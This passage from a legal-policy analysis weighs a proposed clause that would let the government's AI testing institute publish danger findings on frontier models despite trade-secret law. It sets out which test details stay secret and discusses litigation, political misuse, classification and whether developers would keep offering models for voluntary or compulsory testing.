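The FRONTIER Act also sends challenges to that court and provides that filing a suit doesn't suspend an emergency order. But it gives the court ten days to set a schedule, and the notice period in part 5 would be over by then. The exception for constitutional claims is prudent because the Supreme Court reads limits on judicial review narrowly when they would leave no court to hear such a claim, as in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). Under *Monsanto*, a takings claim would normally be for money.

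### The test file under the clause

| Item | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Weights and design details | Secret | Part 4 excludes them |
| (b) The developer's own scores | Secret until the developer publishes them | Part 4 excludes them, even if CAISI used them to check its work |
| (c) The scores the government measured | Overall scores published; individual answers reviewed for excluded details | Parts 1 and 4 |
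| (d) Test questions and methods | Questions withheld; a general description of the test allowed | Part 4 excludes questions only |
| (e) The danger finding | Published by March 26 | Part 2 requires it |
| (f) Developer's name and release date | Name published; date left to present law | Part 1 includes names but not dates |

Naming an unannounced model would reveal that it exists, which is commercially valuable information. Congress could let CAISI name only the developer and say that the model is unreleased. Rivals would still learn that the developer has such a model, but hospitals and banks would know which company to ask about it.

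The override would apply only if a model crossed a danger threshold. Otherwise, its scores would remain under current law, and a developer with a fairly harmless model would have little to fear from the override.

### Arguments for and against

The Trade Secrets Act is a serious obstacle to publishing test results mainly before a launch, so the case for an override rests mostly on that period, when hospitals could still prepare and the developer could still delay the release.

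A published government finding would give readers something to compare with the developer's own account. An opponent could argue that developers already have to publish their own risk results, at least in California. Those results are useful, but the developer chooses the tests, makes the redactions, and can wait until launch day to publish.

Officials could also disclose too much or get a result wrong. Once published, a training method can't be made secret again, and a false finding could cost a developer large orders. The developer would have little remedy, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law on suing the government for negligence, bars claims for libel and misrepresentation. The notice period would catch some mistakes, and the developer's reply would appear beside the finding. The Trade Secrets Act would still apply to an official who knowingly published an excluded secret.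 Congress could add a duty to correct errors promptly, but corrections rarely reach everyone who read the original finding.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. An administration could test a disfavored company's model more often, or set the threshold just below its score. Even if officials had to publish every covered finding, they could still choose what to test. Congress could require CAISI to publish its thresholds in advance and apply them to all comparable models.

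The clause also leaves officials free to classify a finding that meets the legal standard, and if Congress adopted the Hawley–Blumenthal approach, the testing itself would be classified. Congress could require officials to prepare an unclassified version whenever possible and to notify its committees within three days whenever classification blocked publication, similar to the FRONTIER Act's rules for reporting emergency orders to Congress. Such requirements would make classification harder to use as a routine excuse, but the public would still have to rely on committee members to challenge it.

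The most serious objection is that developers would stop giving CAISI their models to test. Those that expect to cross a threshold are the most likely to stop, so CAISI could end up testing mainly the models that least need it. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the institute after it published full reports on their models in 2024, but this shows little about how a developer would react to a warning nine days before a launch, because those reports appeared after release and neither gave a warning like the danger finding. If testing stays voluntary, Congress would have to accept some loss of access or offer developers something in return.

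In a September 2026 letter to senators, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy organizations wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The signers included Consumer Reports, which had sued over the hearing-aid tests when it was called Consumers Union.

Compulsory testing would weaken the objection because a developer could no longer avoid publication by refusing a test. In the earlier example, canceled orders cost the developer $90 million in profit after a danger finding. Under a voluntary system, it could avoid that loss by keeping the model away from CAISI and launching anyway. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the minimum fine would reach $90 million after 90 days. A developer that refused testing also couldn't lawfully launch, so it would lose every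 sale, including those to customers who would have bought the model despite the finding.

Even under compulsion, a developer could send the model late, supply only the version with safeguards on, or make its engineers hard to reach. Congress would therefore have to specify what developers must hand over and when. The bill does this in part by listing code, training data and weights. Compulsion would also strengthen a developer's claim to compensation.
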